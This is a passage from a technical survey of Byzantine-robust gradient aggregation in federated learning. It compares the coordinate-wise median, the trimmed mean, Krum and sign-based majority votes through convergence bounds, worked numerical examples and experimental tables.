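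The bound is loose. For Gaussian data with 1,000 clients, 100 of them Byzantine, 100 points per client and $t = 2$, it is about $0.09\sigma$. The strongest attack would shift the median by about $0.014\sigma$, with a random error of about $0.004\sigma$. The median has no bias of order $1/m$ on symmetric data, but the bound still includes a $1/m$ term because absolute skewness is never below 1 and is about 1.6 for a Gaussian.

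Clients reuse their data in every round, so the current model depends on those data and on whatever the attackers sent before. Yin and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds at every model training could reach, not just at one fixed model. They lay a fine grid over the allowed parameter values, apply the fixed-model bound at each grid point and use the smoothness of the loss to extend it to the points in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters $d$, so $t$ must be about $d$ times a logarithm for the bound to hold at all of them.

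The last step follows the model through the rounds. If the median gradient is never more than $\Delta$ away from the true gradient, then after $T$ rounds

$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta^* \rVert \le \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{L+\lambda}\right)^{T} \lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert + \frac{2}{\lambda}\,\Delta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature of the loss and $L$ the largest. If $L = 10\lambda$, the effect of the starting point shrinks by about 9% per round and is negligible after 100 rounds. The error $2\Delta/\lambda$ remains, and only more data or fewer attackers can reduce it. For losses that aren't convex, such as those of neural networks, the guarantee is weaker: in at least one round, the true gradient is no larger than $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta$.

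The skewness term also appears in other training methods. Yin and colleagues study a one-round method in which every client fully trains its own model and the server takes the median of the results. For quadratic losses, its error has the same three terms. In *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021) reduce communication by doing most of the optimisation on one machine that they assume to be honest, and use the median to combine the gradients from all machines. Their rate also contains the term $1/m$, which they too attribute to skewness.

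The theorem's guarantee covers only small models with very many clients, so the simple rates are best read as a description of how the error scales. The bracket must stay below one half even with the large $t$ that the grid requires, so the number of honest clients must exceed $4d$ times a logarithm. For a basic MNIST classifier with about 7,850 parameters, 60,000 images and a logarithm of about 11, the condition would require roughly 345,000 honest clients, more than there are images. The skewness bound can be just as restrictive. In their linear-regression example, Yin and colleagues prove that $S$ is at most 480. If $S$ were that large, each client would need over 200,000 data points, although the true value is probably much smaller.

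### Tests on evenly divided digits

Yin and colleagues also tested the rules far outside those conditions, with 10 to 40 clients. They divided the 60,000 MNIST training images randomly and evenly among the clients. In the two experiments with repeated rounds, the Byzantine clients replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$ and then computed their gradients as usual. These clients sent moderate values. In the one-round experiment, the Byzantine client trained on random labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

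| Model and clients | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 40 clients, 2 Byzantine | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network, 10 clients, 1 Byzantine | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression in one round, 10 clients, 1 Byzantine | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

With 40 clients, the median recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. With the convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, it recovered about 10 of the 17 lost points, while the trimmed mean recovered more than 13. The trimmed mean was set to tolerate exactly the true number of attackers, so it averaged eight of the ten values in each coordinate, while the median averaged only two. Averaging so few values probably lowered the median's accuracy, since each client used just 10% of its images per round and the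 gradients were noisy.

The experiments include no run of the median without attackers, so the remaining gap of 6.9 points could come from the attack or from the median's inefficiency. They also don't test the weak case of many clients with little data each, since every client held at least 1,500 images and there were never more than 40 clients. They support the claim that a few clients sending plausible values can badly damage the mean, and that the median limits the damage.

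### The penalty for many parameters

The simple rates leave out the number of parameters, which can matter more than any quantity they include. The bound of Yin and colleagues is proportional to the square root of the gradient's variance summed over all $d$ coordinates. If each coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum is $d\sigma^2$, so the bound includes a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 1,000 for a million parameters.

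Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, argue that this is far from the best possible. They assume only that the gradient's variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, including directions that combine many coordinates, and they drop the condition on skewness. Under this assumption of bounded covariance, and leaving out $\sigma$ and logarithms, they compare

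$$\text{median: } \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{d}{m} + \frac{d^2}{nm}}, \qquad \text{lower bound for any method: } \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{m} + \frac{d}{nm}}.$$

The median's rate is worse by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in both parts. The part with $f$ is unavoidable. Zhu and colleagues cite results showing that the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have a worst-case error at least this large. The part without $f$, however, is only an upper bound, and the grid argument inflates it. At one fixed model with independent Gaussian coordinates, the median's random error is just 25% above that of the mean, for any $d$.

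The share of attackers now appears under a square root because of rare large values. Suppose a data point is 100 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.01 and its variance is about 1. If each client averages 100 points, about 1% of clients will send a value near 1 and the rest will send 0. The server can't distinguish the case where those clients are honest and the true mean is 0.01 from the case where they are attackers and the true mean is 0. An error of order 0.01 is unavoidable, and this equals $\sqrt{(f/n)/m}$ for 1% attackers. The absolute skewness of this distribution is about 100, so a tight bound on skewness excludes it. Under that stronger assumption, the attack term falls to $(f/n)/\sqrt{m} = 0.001$, ten times smaller. Zhu and colleagues object that the stronger assumptions are hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice.

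The factor $\sqrt{d}$ arises because such errors add up across coordinates, as the million small shifts did in the earlier example. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) calls this dependence on dimension a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules.

Rules that look at all coordinates together can avoid much of the penalty. Filtering, one of the rules Zhu and colleagues study, finds the direction in which the clients' vectors vary most. If the variance there is greater than honest clients would plausibly produce, the server gives less weight to the vectors farthest out in that direction and repeats the check. An attack that is tiny in each coordinate can stand out along such a direction. But the computation needed for the basic version grows with $d^3$, so for their experiments they cut each layer of the network into blocks of 1,000 parameters. They divided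 the data randomly among 100 clients, 20 of which were malicious. Filtering did well under every attack they tried, while the median failed under one.

The error of Zhao and colleagues' rule scales well with the share of attackers but is still a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ above the optimum. They cite a proof that, under standard computational hardness assumptions, no fast method can be optimal in both the share of attackers and the dimension $d$ when gradients are sub-exponential.

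The penalty is smaller if most parameters of the best model are zero. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) combines the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean with a method that favours such sparse models. If only $s$ of the $d$ parameters differ from zero, the error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{nm}} + \frac{f}{n}\sqrt{\frac{s}{m}}.$$

If only 100 of a million parameters matter, the factor in the sampling term is about 37, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{d}$. The result covers sparse linear regression and support vector machine classifiers, but not neural networks, whose trained parameters are mostly nonzero.

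## Theory: where training stops when honest clients differ

The error bounds that assume a common data distribution do not apply when clients' distributions differ. Training with the median stops where the median gradient is zero, but the clients' average loss is lowest where the mean gradient is zero. The two points differ because of the mean–median gap, which is the difference between the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the honest clients' gradients.

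### Three clients and no attacker

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single parameter $x$ and three clients, whose losses are $(x-a)^2/2$ with $a = 1$, $2$ and $10$. Each client's gradient is $x - a$, so

$$\text{median gradient: } x - 2, \qquad \text{mean gradient: } x - \tfrac{13}{3}.$$

The median rule settles at 2, while the average loss is lowest at $13/3$, or about 4.33. At 2, the clients send gradients of 1, 0 and −8. Their median is 0, so the model stops moving, although the mean gradient is still $-7/3$. The average loss there is about 10.8, which is about 2.7 above its minimum of 8.1.

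Training with the median still lowers the average loss from a poor starting point. At $x = 0$ the average loss is 17.5, and the median rule achieves about 70% of the possible reduction before it stops. But if training starts at $13/3$, the best model, the median gradient is $7/3$, so the rule moves the model back toward 2, and more rounds only bring it closer.

If the third client's best value were 1,000 instead of 10, the median rule would still settle at 2. If the 10 came from an attacker, the honest optimum would be 1.5, and 2 would be a good answer. The server receives the same numbers whether the third client is honest or an attacker.

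When the model has one parameter and the clients' losses curve upward, the median rule settles at the median of the clients' best values, however steep each client's loss is. A client's gradient is positive when the model lies above that client's best value and negative when it lies below, so the median gradient is zero at the median best value. Multiplying the third client's loss by ten would move the point of lowest average loss to about 8.6, but the median rule would still settle at 2.

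### The convergence theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any division of the data. They assume an odd number of honest clients whose gradients are correct on average, and an average loss $\mathcal{L}_H$ with curvature of at most $L$. Write $M_t$ for the median gradient in round $t$, and let $\sigma_M^2$ bound its variance in each coordinate. With a step size of $1/\sqrt{Td}$, and enough rounds $T$ for that step to be small,

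$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{T}}\big(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_1)-\mathcal{L}^*\big) + \frac{2L\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sigma_M^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t) - \mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \theta_t]\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the average squared size of the true gradient during training. On the right:

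- The first term depends on how far the starting loss is above the minimum. A hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.
- The second term comes from the randomness of the median when clients compute gradients on random batches of data. It shrinks at the same rate, because longer training uses smaller steps.
- The third term is the squared mean–median gap, averaged over the models that training passes through. Since it is an average and not a sum, it doesn't shrink as $T$ grows unless the gap itself does.

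A single round shows where the third term comes from. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $M$ the median gradient, without noise. For a step size $\gamma \le 1/L$, the smoothness of the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert g - M\rVert^2\Big).$$

The loss is certain to fall only while the true gradient is longer than the gap. Otherwise, a step can raise the loss, as happens in the example when training starts at $13/3$.

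A constructed example with one parameter shows that no proof can remove the third term in general. With three clients whose best values are 0, 1 and 5, the median rule settles at 1, while the average loss is lowest at 2. The gap is exactly 1 everywhere, so the true gradient still has size 1 where training stops. The example is weak evidence of how large the gap is in practice. The bound can also be pessimistic. The median gradient is zero where training stops, so the remaining gradient equals the gap at that point, however large the gap was earlier.

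### Symmetric, split and skewed clients

The gap is zero if the honest values in each coordinate are symmetric around their mean. It is also zero at any model that fits every client's data perfectly, because all the gradients are zero there. Models with far more parameters than data can come close to this, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a modified robust method can then reach the exact optimum.

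Near-symmetry is not enough, as their example of clients holding +1 or −1 shows. Suppose 51 clients have a best value of +1 and 50 have −1, with the same kind of loss as before. The average loss is lowest at about 0.01, but the median rule settles at 1. If one client switches from +1 to −1, the average optimum moves by only 0.02, but the median rule's answer jumps by 2 because no client has a value near the middle. The mean and median of a set of numbers never differ by more than one standard deviation, and here they differ by almost that much.

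Uneven class mixes can have the same effect. Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, consider clients whose data differ only in their class proportions. If $p_{ic}$ is the share of class $c$ in client $i$'s data and $\Gamma_c$ is the expected gradient on that class, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,g_i = \sum_c p_{ic}\,\Gamma_c.$$

With two classes, A and B, this formula implies that every coordinate of a client's expected gradient moves steadily from its value for B to its value for A as the client's share of A rises. The same client is therefore in the middle in every coordinate, and the median gradient is that client's expected gradient. The table applies this to 101 clients.

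| Which clients hold class A | True share of A | Share of A the median trains on |
|---|---|---|
| All, with shares spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 clients, half of whose data are A | 5% | 0% |
| 51 clients, half of whose data are A | 25% | 50% |

In the second row, training proceeds as though class A didn't exist. In the third, a bare majority of clients holds A, and the median doubles A's weight. Rare classes held by few clients are therefore especially at risk. When Karimireddy and colleagues trained on digits with very unequal class sizes and no attackers, the model learned only the two or three most common classes. With three or more classes, different coordinates can take their median from different clients, so the result may not match any class mix.

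Other robust rules can fail in a similar way. In an illustration by Bao and He, the honest gradients form two clusters, and three standard rules select the cluster with more clients even though nobody attacks. If each cluster held one class, the model would predict the larger cluster's class for every input.

### Majority votes on signs

The same bias affects signSGD with majority vote, a method designed to reduce communication. Each client sends only the sign of each coordinate of its gradient, which takes one bit instead of the usual 32. The server then moves each parameter by a fixed step against the majority sign.

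Chen and colleagues prove that the majority sign equals the sign of the coordinate-wise median whenever the number of clients is odd and the median isn't zero, even though this method never calculates a median. If the median is positive, so are the $(n-1)/2$ values above it, and together with the median they form a majority. At $x = 3$ in the three-client example, the gradients are 2, 1 and −7. Two of the three signs are positive, so the vote decreases $x$ towards 2. The mean gradient is $-4/3$, so increasing $x$ would reduce the average loss.

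Like the median, the vote also resists attack. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) proves convergence when fewer than half the clients are adversarial. The original paper, *signSGD* (2018), proves a faster rate for the vote if the gradient noise is symmetric with a single peak. But both analyses assume that all honest clients estimate the same gradient. For clients with different data, the bound of Chen and colleagues again contains the mean–median gap. It also contains a noise term, $2d\sigma_M$, that doesn't shrink with $T$, because noise can flip the sign of a small median.

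Safaryan and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods*, attribute the difficulty to scale. Signs do not show how large a client's loss is, so multiplying one client's loss by ten changes the average loss but none of the votes. This is easy to overlook in an analysis. The paper originally included a convergence theorem for a related sign method with differing clients, but a later correction restricts the theorem to clients that share one objective, because the proof relied on that unstated assumption.

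Randomizing the signs can preserve some information about gradient size. In *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) let a client with gradient $v$ send a plus with probability $(1 + v/R)/2$, where $R$ is a limit on the gradient's size. The average sign is then $v/R$, so larger gradients have more influence. However, in *Revisiting Distributed Sign-Based Variance Reduction*, Jiang, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that a majority vote on these signs is still biased. If three clients have average signs of $u$, $u$ and $-2u$, the mean gradient is zero but the expected vote is $u^3$.

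Even though their example starts training at the best model and uses exact gradients, the average size of the true gradient can't stay below $1/1542$, or about 0.00065, in the long run. A vote on ordinary signs would settle where the true gradient is 0.25, so random signs remove nearly all of the bias in this case. To remove the rest, Jiang, Li and Zhang have the server track the average gradient and take signs only afterwards. Because this method uses averaging, it is again vulnerable to a single false message.

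Sign votes are still used. *SignMuon* (2026) applies them to language-model training on eight machines. An operator who controls all the data can shuffle it among the machines so that their gradients differ only by chance. Chen and colleagues note that federated learning does not allow this shuffling.

### Why larger batches do not help

Larger batches reduce only the sampling noise in a client's gradient, which Bao and He call the inner deviation. They don't change the outer deviation, which comes from the client's own data distribution.

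Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, separate the two effects for regression with fresh data in every round. Their error bound has one part due to noisy labels, which is inversely proportional to the batch size, and a second part, the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ multiplied by the differences between the clients' true models, which doesn't shrink as the batch grows. They assume that $\kappa$ is of order $f/n$, so the second part would vanish without attackers. The plain median doesn't satisfy that assumption, because its $\kappa$ stays above a fixed constant however few attackers there are, as Allouah and colleagues prove.

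Larger batches can even widen the gap. In the example with 51 clients at +1 and 50 at −1, if random sampling adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each gradient, the two groups overlap and the median rule settles around 0.014, close to the correct 0.01. With batches a hundred times larger, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the groups separate, and the rule settles around 0.77. With exact gradients, it settles at 1. The noise fills the empty space between the groups that made the median unstable, but it also makes each round less accurate.

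Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on MNIST with sign votes and gave each client data from only one or two digits. When clients computed gradients on all their data, training got stuck and the true gradient stayed roughly constant, but it kept falling when they used random batches of 128 images. The researchers propose adding artificial noise to the gradients as a remedy, which relies on the same effect.

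### Whether the average is the right target

In all these results, any departure from the lowest average loss counts as an error. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) questions whether the lowest average loss is the right target, because a model's users may differ from the clients whose data trained it. The next table gives the losses of the three clients with best values 1, 2 and 10 under three compromises.

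| Model | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Average loss | Total distance from best values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the median | 0.5 | 0 | 32 | 10.8 | 9 |
| 4.33, the mean | 5.6 | 2.7 | 16.1 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| 5.5, the lowest worst-case loss | 10.1 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 12.5 |

The median has the smallest total distance, and two of the three clients do better with it than with the mean, but the third client's loss doubles. A server designed to protect the worst-served client would choose 5.5, which is even farther from the median than the mean is. Doubts about the mean therefore don't necessarily support using the median.

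A better argument is that the median gives clients less reason to lie. Client 1 could get exactly the model it prefers under the mean by claiming a best value of −9, but no false claim can bring the median below 2. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) cites Moulin's 1980 proof that the one-dimensional median is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. Strategyproofness requires an odd number of clients or a suitable way to break ties. If two clients prefer 0 and 1 and the server takes the midpoint, the first can claim −1 and get 0.

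El-Mhamdi and colleagues also say that the geometric median follows a fairness principle, "one voter, one vote with a unit force". Each client pulls the result towards its own vector with equal force, however far away that vector is. The coordinate-wise median does the same within each coordinate.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the coordinate-wise median for this reason when it combines the preferences of people who rate a language model's answers. The paper proves a limit on what raters can gain by misreporting, and the limit falls as they supply more data. But it also proves that with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit.

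The median also helps when gradients are occasionally extreme. *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) proves that training with the median of sampled gradients converges under noise so heavy-tailed that training with their mean does not.

With many parameters, the median is harder to defend as a compromise between clients, because the median of their gradients may not be the gradient of any loss function, in which case training isn't minimising one. In a true gradient, the rate at which the first coordinate changes with the second parameter equals the rate at which the second coordinate changes with the first parameter. If the median takes its first coordinate from one client and its second from another, these rates generally differ. The trained model then can't be described as the best one under some other weighting of the clients.

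## Theory: worst-case error and the price of not knowing the number of attackers

The mean–median gap depends on the particular group of honest clients, and a server can't measure it without knowing who is honest. A second body of theory instead compares aggregation rules by their worst-case error, the largest error that any honest vectors and any attack could cause, relative to how much the honest vectors differ. For the median, this worst case stays large even when there are few or no attackers, because the median always guards against the largest possible minority of attackers.

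### From one round to the final model

Allouah and colleagues call an aggregation rule $F$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar x_S \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the group. The inequality has to hold for every group because any $n-f$ clients could turn out to be the honest ones. The right side is $\kappa$ times the group's variance, so if the honest clients agree exactly, the rule must return their common vector. If $\kappa = 1$, the squared error can be as large as the variance. A server that followed one honest client picked at random would do equally badly on average.

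In training, the vectors are gradients and the variance of the honest ones is at most $G^2$. The aggregated gradient therefore has a squared error of at most $\kappa G^2$ in every round. By the one-round inequality in the previous section, the loss must fall whenever the squared true gradient is larger than that. Adding up $T$ rounds with step size $1/L$ shows that in at least one of them

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t) \rVert^2 \le \kappa G^2 + \frac{2L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}.$$

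The server can't observe the true gradient, so it doesn't know which round that was. Allouah and colleagues have it return the model whose aggregated gradient was smallest, and they prove that this model satisfies the bound from the first section, with a floor of $4\kappa G^2$. In the worst case, any method leaves a squared gradient of at least order $(f/n)\,G^2$, so a rule is of optimal order if its $\kappa$ shrinks in proportion to the share of attackers.

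### Published bounds and exact values

Allouah and colleagues prove these coefficients, assuming that the trimmed mean has the correct tolerance $\hat f = f$:

$$\text{median: } 4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2, \qquad \text{trimmed mean: } \frac{6f}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-2f}, \qquad \text{any rule: at least } \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

With 20 clients, two of them Byzantine, these come to about 5.1, 0.84 and 0.125.

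The proof for the median uses the fact that, in a single coordinate, the median minimises the total distance to all $n$ values. Let $D$ be its distance from the honest mean $\bar x$. Moving from $\bar x$ to the median brings each false value closer by at most $D$, which saves at most $fD$ in total. It also changes the distance to each honest value $x_i$ by at least $D - 2|x_i - \bar x|$. The total can't rise, so

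$$(n-f)D - 2\sum_{i \in H}|x_i - \bar x| \le fD, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D \le \frac{2}{n-2f}\sum_{i\in H}|x_i-\bar x|.$$

The right-hand side is $2(n-f)/(n-2f)$ times the average distance of an honest value from the mean, so it does not depend on the size of the false values. The square of that average distance is at most the variance, so squaring both sides gives the coefficient.

The coefficients for the median and the trimmed mean are only upper bounds. Bareilles and colleagues define $\kappa^*$ as a rule's exact worst-case ratio and point out that several published coefficients are loose, although researchers had considered them tight.

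For the median and the trimmed mean, a short calculation gives $\kappa^*$ exactly. It needs one fact: if $N$ numbers have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of any $q$ of them lies within $\sigma\sqrt{(N-q)/q}$ of the average of all $N$. Raising one input never lowers a trimmed mean, so the strongest upward attack is to send $f$ huge values. The server drops these, together with the $\hat f - f$ largest honest values and the $\hat f$ smallest. The average of the rest is no higher than the average of the top $n-f-\hat f$ honest values. Setting $N = n-f$ and $q = n-f-\hat f$ gives

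$$\kappa^* = \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f} \qquad \text{for } f \le \hat f.$$

The error reaches this limit when $\hat f$ honest clients share one low value and the other honest clients share a higher one. With $\hat f = f$, the formula equals the lower bound that applies to every rule, so a trimmed mean with the correct tolerance is exactly optimal by this measure. The median is the trimmed mean with the largest possible $\hat f$, which is 9 for 20 clients, so its exact value with two attackers is $9/(20-2-9) = 1$.

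The next table compares the published upper bounds with the true worst case for 20 clients. The figures for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues, who slightly improved the earlier bound for Krum. Multi-Krum here averages $n-f$ vectors.

| Rule | Upper bound, $f=2$ | True worst case, $f=2$ | Upper bound, $f=8$ | True worst case, $f=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 3 |
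| Trimmed mean, $\hat f = f$ | 0.84 | 0.125 | 36 | 2 |
| Krum | 6.6 | at least 1 | 17.5 | at least 3 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.6 | at least 0.5 | 17.3 | at least 2 |

Choosing a rule by its upper bound can lead to the wrong choice. With eight attackers, the trimmed mean has a smaller worst-case error than the median, although their upper bounds are about equal. Krum's worst-case error is at least as large as the median's, because the lower bound for Krum is the same formula as the median's exact value, yet Krum has a much smaller upper bound.

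With two attackers, the median's true worst case is a fifth of its published bound but still eight times the trimmed mean's. The median's worst case also hardly improves as attackers become rarer. With one attacker among 20 clients, it is 0.9, compared with 0.06 for the trimmed mean. The median's guaranteed floor therefore stays of order $G^2$, although the unavoidable floor shrinks with $f/n$.

### The cost when nobody attacks

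Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, take the case in which every client is honest but the server uses a robust rule anyway. The no-attack error $\varepsilon$ is the worst-case squared error of the rule in that case, divided by the variance of the $n$ vectors. They prove that it grows with the tolerance:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-\hat f}.$$

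A simple example shows why. Suppose $n-\hat f$ clients send 0 and $\hat f$ clients send 1. A rule that withstands $\hat f$ attackers must return 0, since the clients that sent 1 could all be Byzantine, in which case the honest clients all agree on 0. If every client is honest, the correct mean is $\hat f/n$ and the variance is $\hat f(n-\hat f)/n^2$, which gives the ratio above. The trimmed mean attains the bound, as setting $f=0$ in the exact formula shows. The median again behaves as if the server had chosen the largest possible tolerance.

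For 20 clients that means 11 at 0 and 9 at 1. The mean is 0.45 and the variance 0.2475, while the median is 0. Its squared error is 0.2025, or $9/11$ of the variance. A trimmed mean with $\hat f = 2$ drops two zeros and two ones and returns $7/16$, or about 0.44, which is close to the mean. The trimmed mean's worst case is 18 clients at 0 and two at 1. It then returns 0 instead of 0.1, and its squared error is $1/9$ of the variance. The median also returns 0, so it is no more accurate in this case, and it can be much less accurate in others. With 1,000 clients, the median's $\varepsilon$ is $499/501$, almost 1.

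Yang and colleagues show that the error from a single round need not average out over training. They prove tight lower bounds on the convergence of gradient descent with robust aggregation rules, and their experiments agree with these bounds. One bound covers non-convex losses, and the other covers losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least $2\mu$ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Under that condition, any model with a zero gradient minimizes the loss, so any remaining error comes from the aggregation rule and not from a suboptimal stationary point.

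Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove a more general version that allows attackers and several local steps per round. Without attackers, it states that for some clients' losses the long-run errors satisfy

$$\text{average squared gradient} \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-\hat f}\,G^2, \qquad \text{excess loss} \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-\hat f}\cdot\frac{G^2}{2\mu},$$

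unless the step size happens to leave the model at its starting point forever.

The same 20 clients illustrate both bounds if each has the loss $(x-a)^2/2$, with $a=0$ for 11 clients and $a=1$ for 9. Training with the median settles at 0, but the average loss is lowest at 0.45. The squared gradient at 0 is 0.2025, which is $9/11$ of $G^2$, and the excess loss is about 0.101. For a trimmed mean with $\hat f=2$, the same theorem guarantees a worst-case floor of only $G^2/9$. These bounds describe the least favourable clients, and neither rule would be biased if the clients were symmetric.

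### Guessing the number of attackers

A server that uses the trimmed mean has to guess $f$, and guessing too low has very different consequences from guessing too high. If its guess $\hat f$ is too low, false values of any size can survive the trimming, as in the earlier example with seven clients. Chen, Zhang and Huang extend this result from a single aggregation to all of training. For every $\hat f < f$, they construct an aggregation rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers, a set of well-behaved losses and an attack that together make the loss grow without limit, whatever the starting model and constant step size.

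If $\hat f \ge f$, the error stays bounded but grows with $\hat f$. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that every rule with tolerance $\hat f$ has

$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

The example with $n-\hat f$ clients at 0 and $\hat f$ at 1 also proves this. The rule must still return 0, but if the $f$ attackers are among the clients that sent 0, the honest mean is $\hat f/(n-f)$, which is farther from 0 than before. Dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives the bound. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove an upper bound whose coefficient is at most 84 times the lower bound. They use Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing, which first averages each vector with those closest to it. The exact calculation above removes the factor of 84, since the plain trimmed mean attains the lower bound.

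The table gives the exact worst case for 20 clients.

| True number of attackers $f$ | Trimmed mean, $\hat f = f$ | Trimmed mean, $\hat f = 4$ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 0.75 | unlimited | 1.80 |
| 9 | 4.50 | unlimited | 4.50 |

Because its tolerance is fixed, the median's disadvantage relative to a well-chosen trimmed mean is largest when attackers are rare, and it disappears when they fall just short of half. A server that is sure it has at most four attackers among its 20 clients would do better with a trimmed mean set to $\hat f=4$, whose worst case is less than a third of the median's in every row where the assumption holds. However, a fifth attacker would remove the trimmed mean's guarantee, while the median's would only weaken from 1.29 to 1.5. The case for the median therefore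 depends on how uncertain the server is about $f$.

For training with local steps, Chen, Zhang and Huang prove an upper bound whose floor is $90\kappa G^2$. This floor depends on $n$, $f$ and $\hat f$ in the same way as their lower bound if the rule's $\kappa$ is of optimal order, but the constants in the two bounds differ too much for the theory to predict the error of an actual run.

They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and trimmed means of different tolerances. One of these is the median, although they don't label it as such, because dropping seven of the 16 values from each end leaves the middle two, and their mean is the median. The attackers sent random noise. The Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ is the full weight for each class, so $\alpha=0.1$ makes the clients' data extremely uneven. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

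| Tolerance $\hat f$ | No attackers, $\alpha=0.1$ | No attackers, $\alpha=10$ | 4 attackers, $\alpha=0.1$ | 4 attackers, $\alpha=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 (the median) | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Setting the tolerance one below the number of attackers was almost as bad as using the mean, which did no better than guessing among ten classes. Without attackers, setting it too high lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points on nearly even data (at a tolerance of five, which the table omits), but by up to 22 points on very uneven data. A minimum error proportional to $G^2$ would suggest this difference.

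At $\alpha = 0.1$, the trimmed mean with $\hat f=4$ did better with four attackers than with none, which goes against the worst-case ranking ($\kappa^*$ is 0.5 with attackers and 0.33 without). This is probably because the attack was crude. Its random noise fills many of the places that the server trims, so the server discards fewer honest values. A subtler attack would not help in this way. The results also include no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

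### Where the number of parameters enters

Published bounds on the median's worst-case error differ in whether they grow with the number of parameters $d$. Karimireddy and colleagues, in their paper on heterogeneous data, bound the squared error by a multiple of $d\,(f/n)\,\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. Their version of the median first averages the vectors in small random groups, called buckets. The later coefficient of Allouah and colleagues doesn't contain $d$.

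Both results are upper bounds, so they don't contradict each other. The factor $d$ is unnecessary. In each coordinate, the median's squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance in that coordinate, and summing over coordinates bounds the total squared error by $\kappa$ times the total variance, for any $d$. A factor of $d$ appears if a proof replaces each coordinate's variance with the total variance before summing. Karimireddy and colleagues suspected that their factor came from measuring the spread of whole vectors instead of single coordinates.

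A more recent bound seems to bring the dimension back. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness*, define robustness with distances that aren't squared:

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_H \rVert \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert x_i - \bar x_H\rVert.$$

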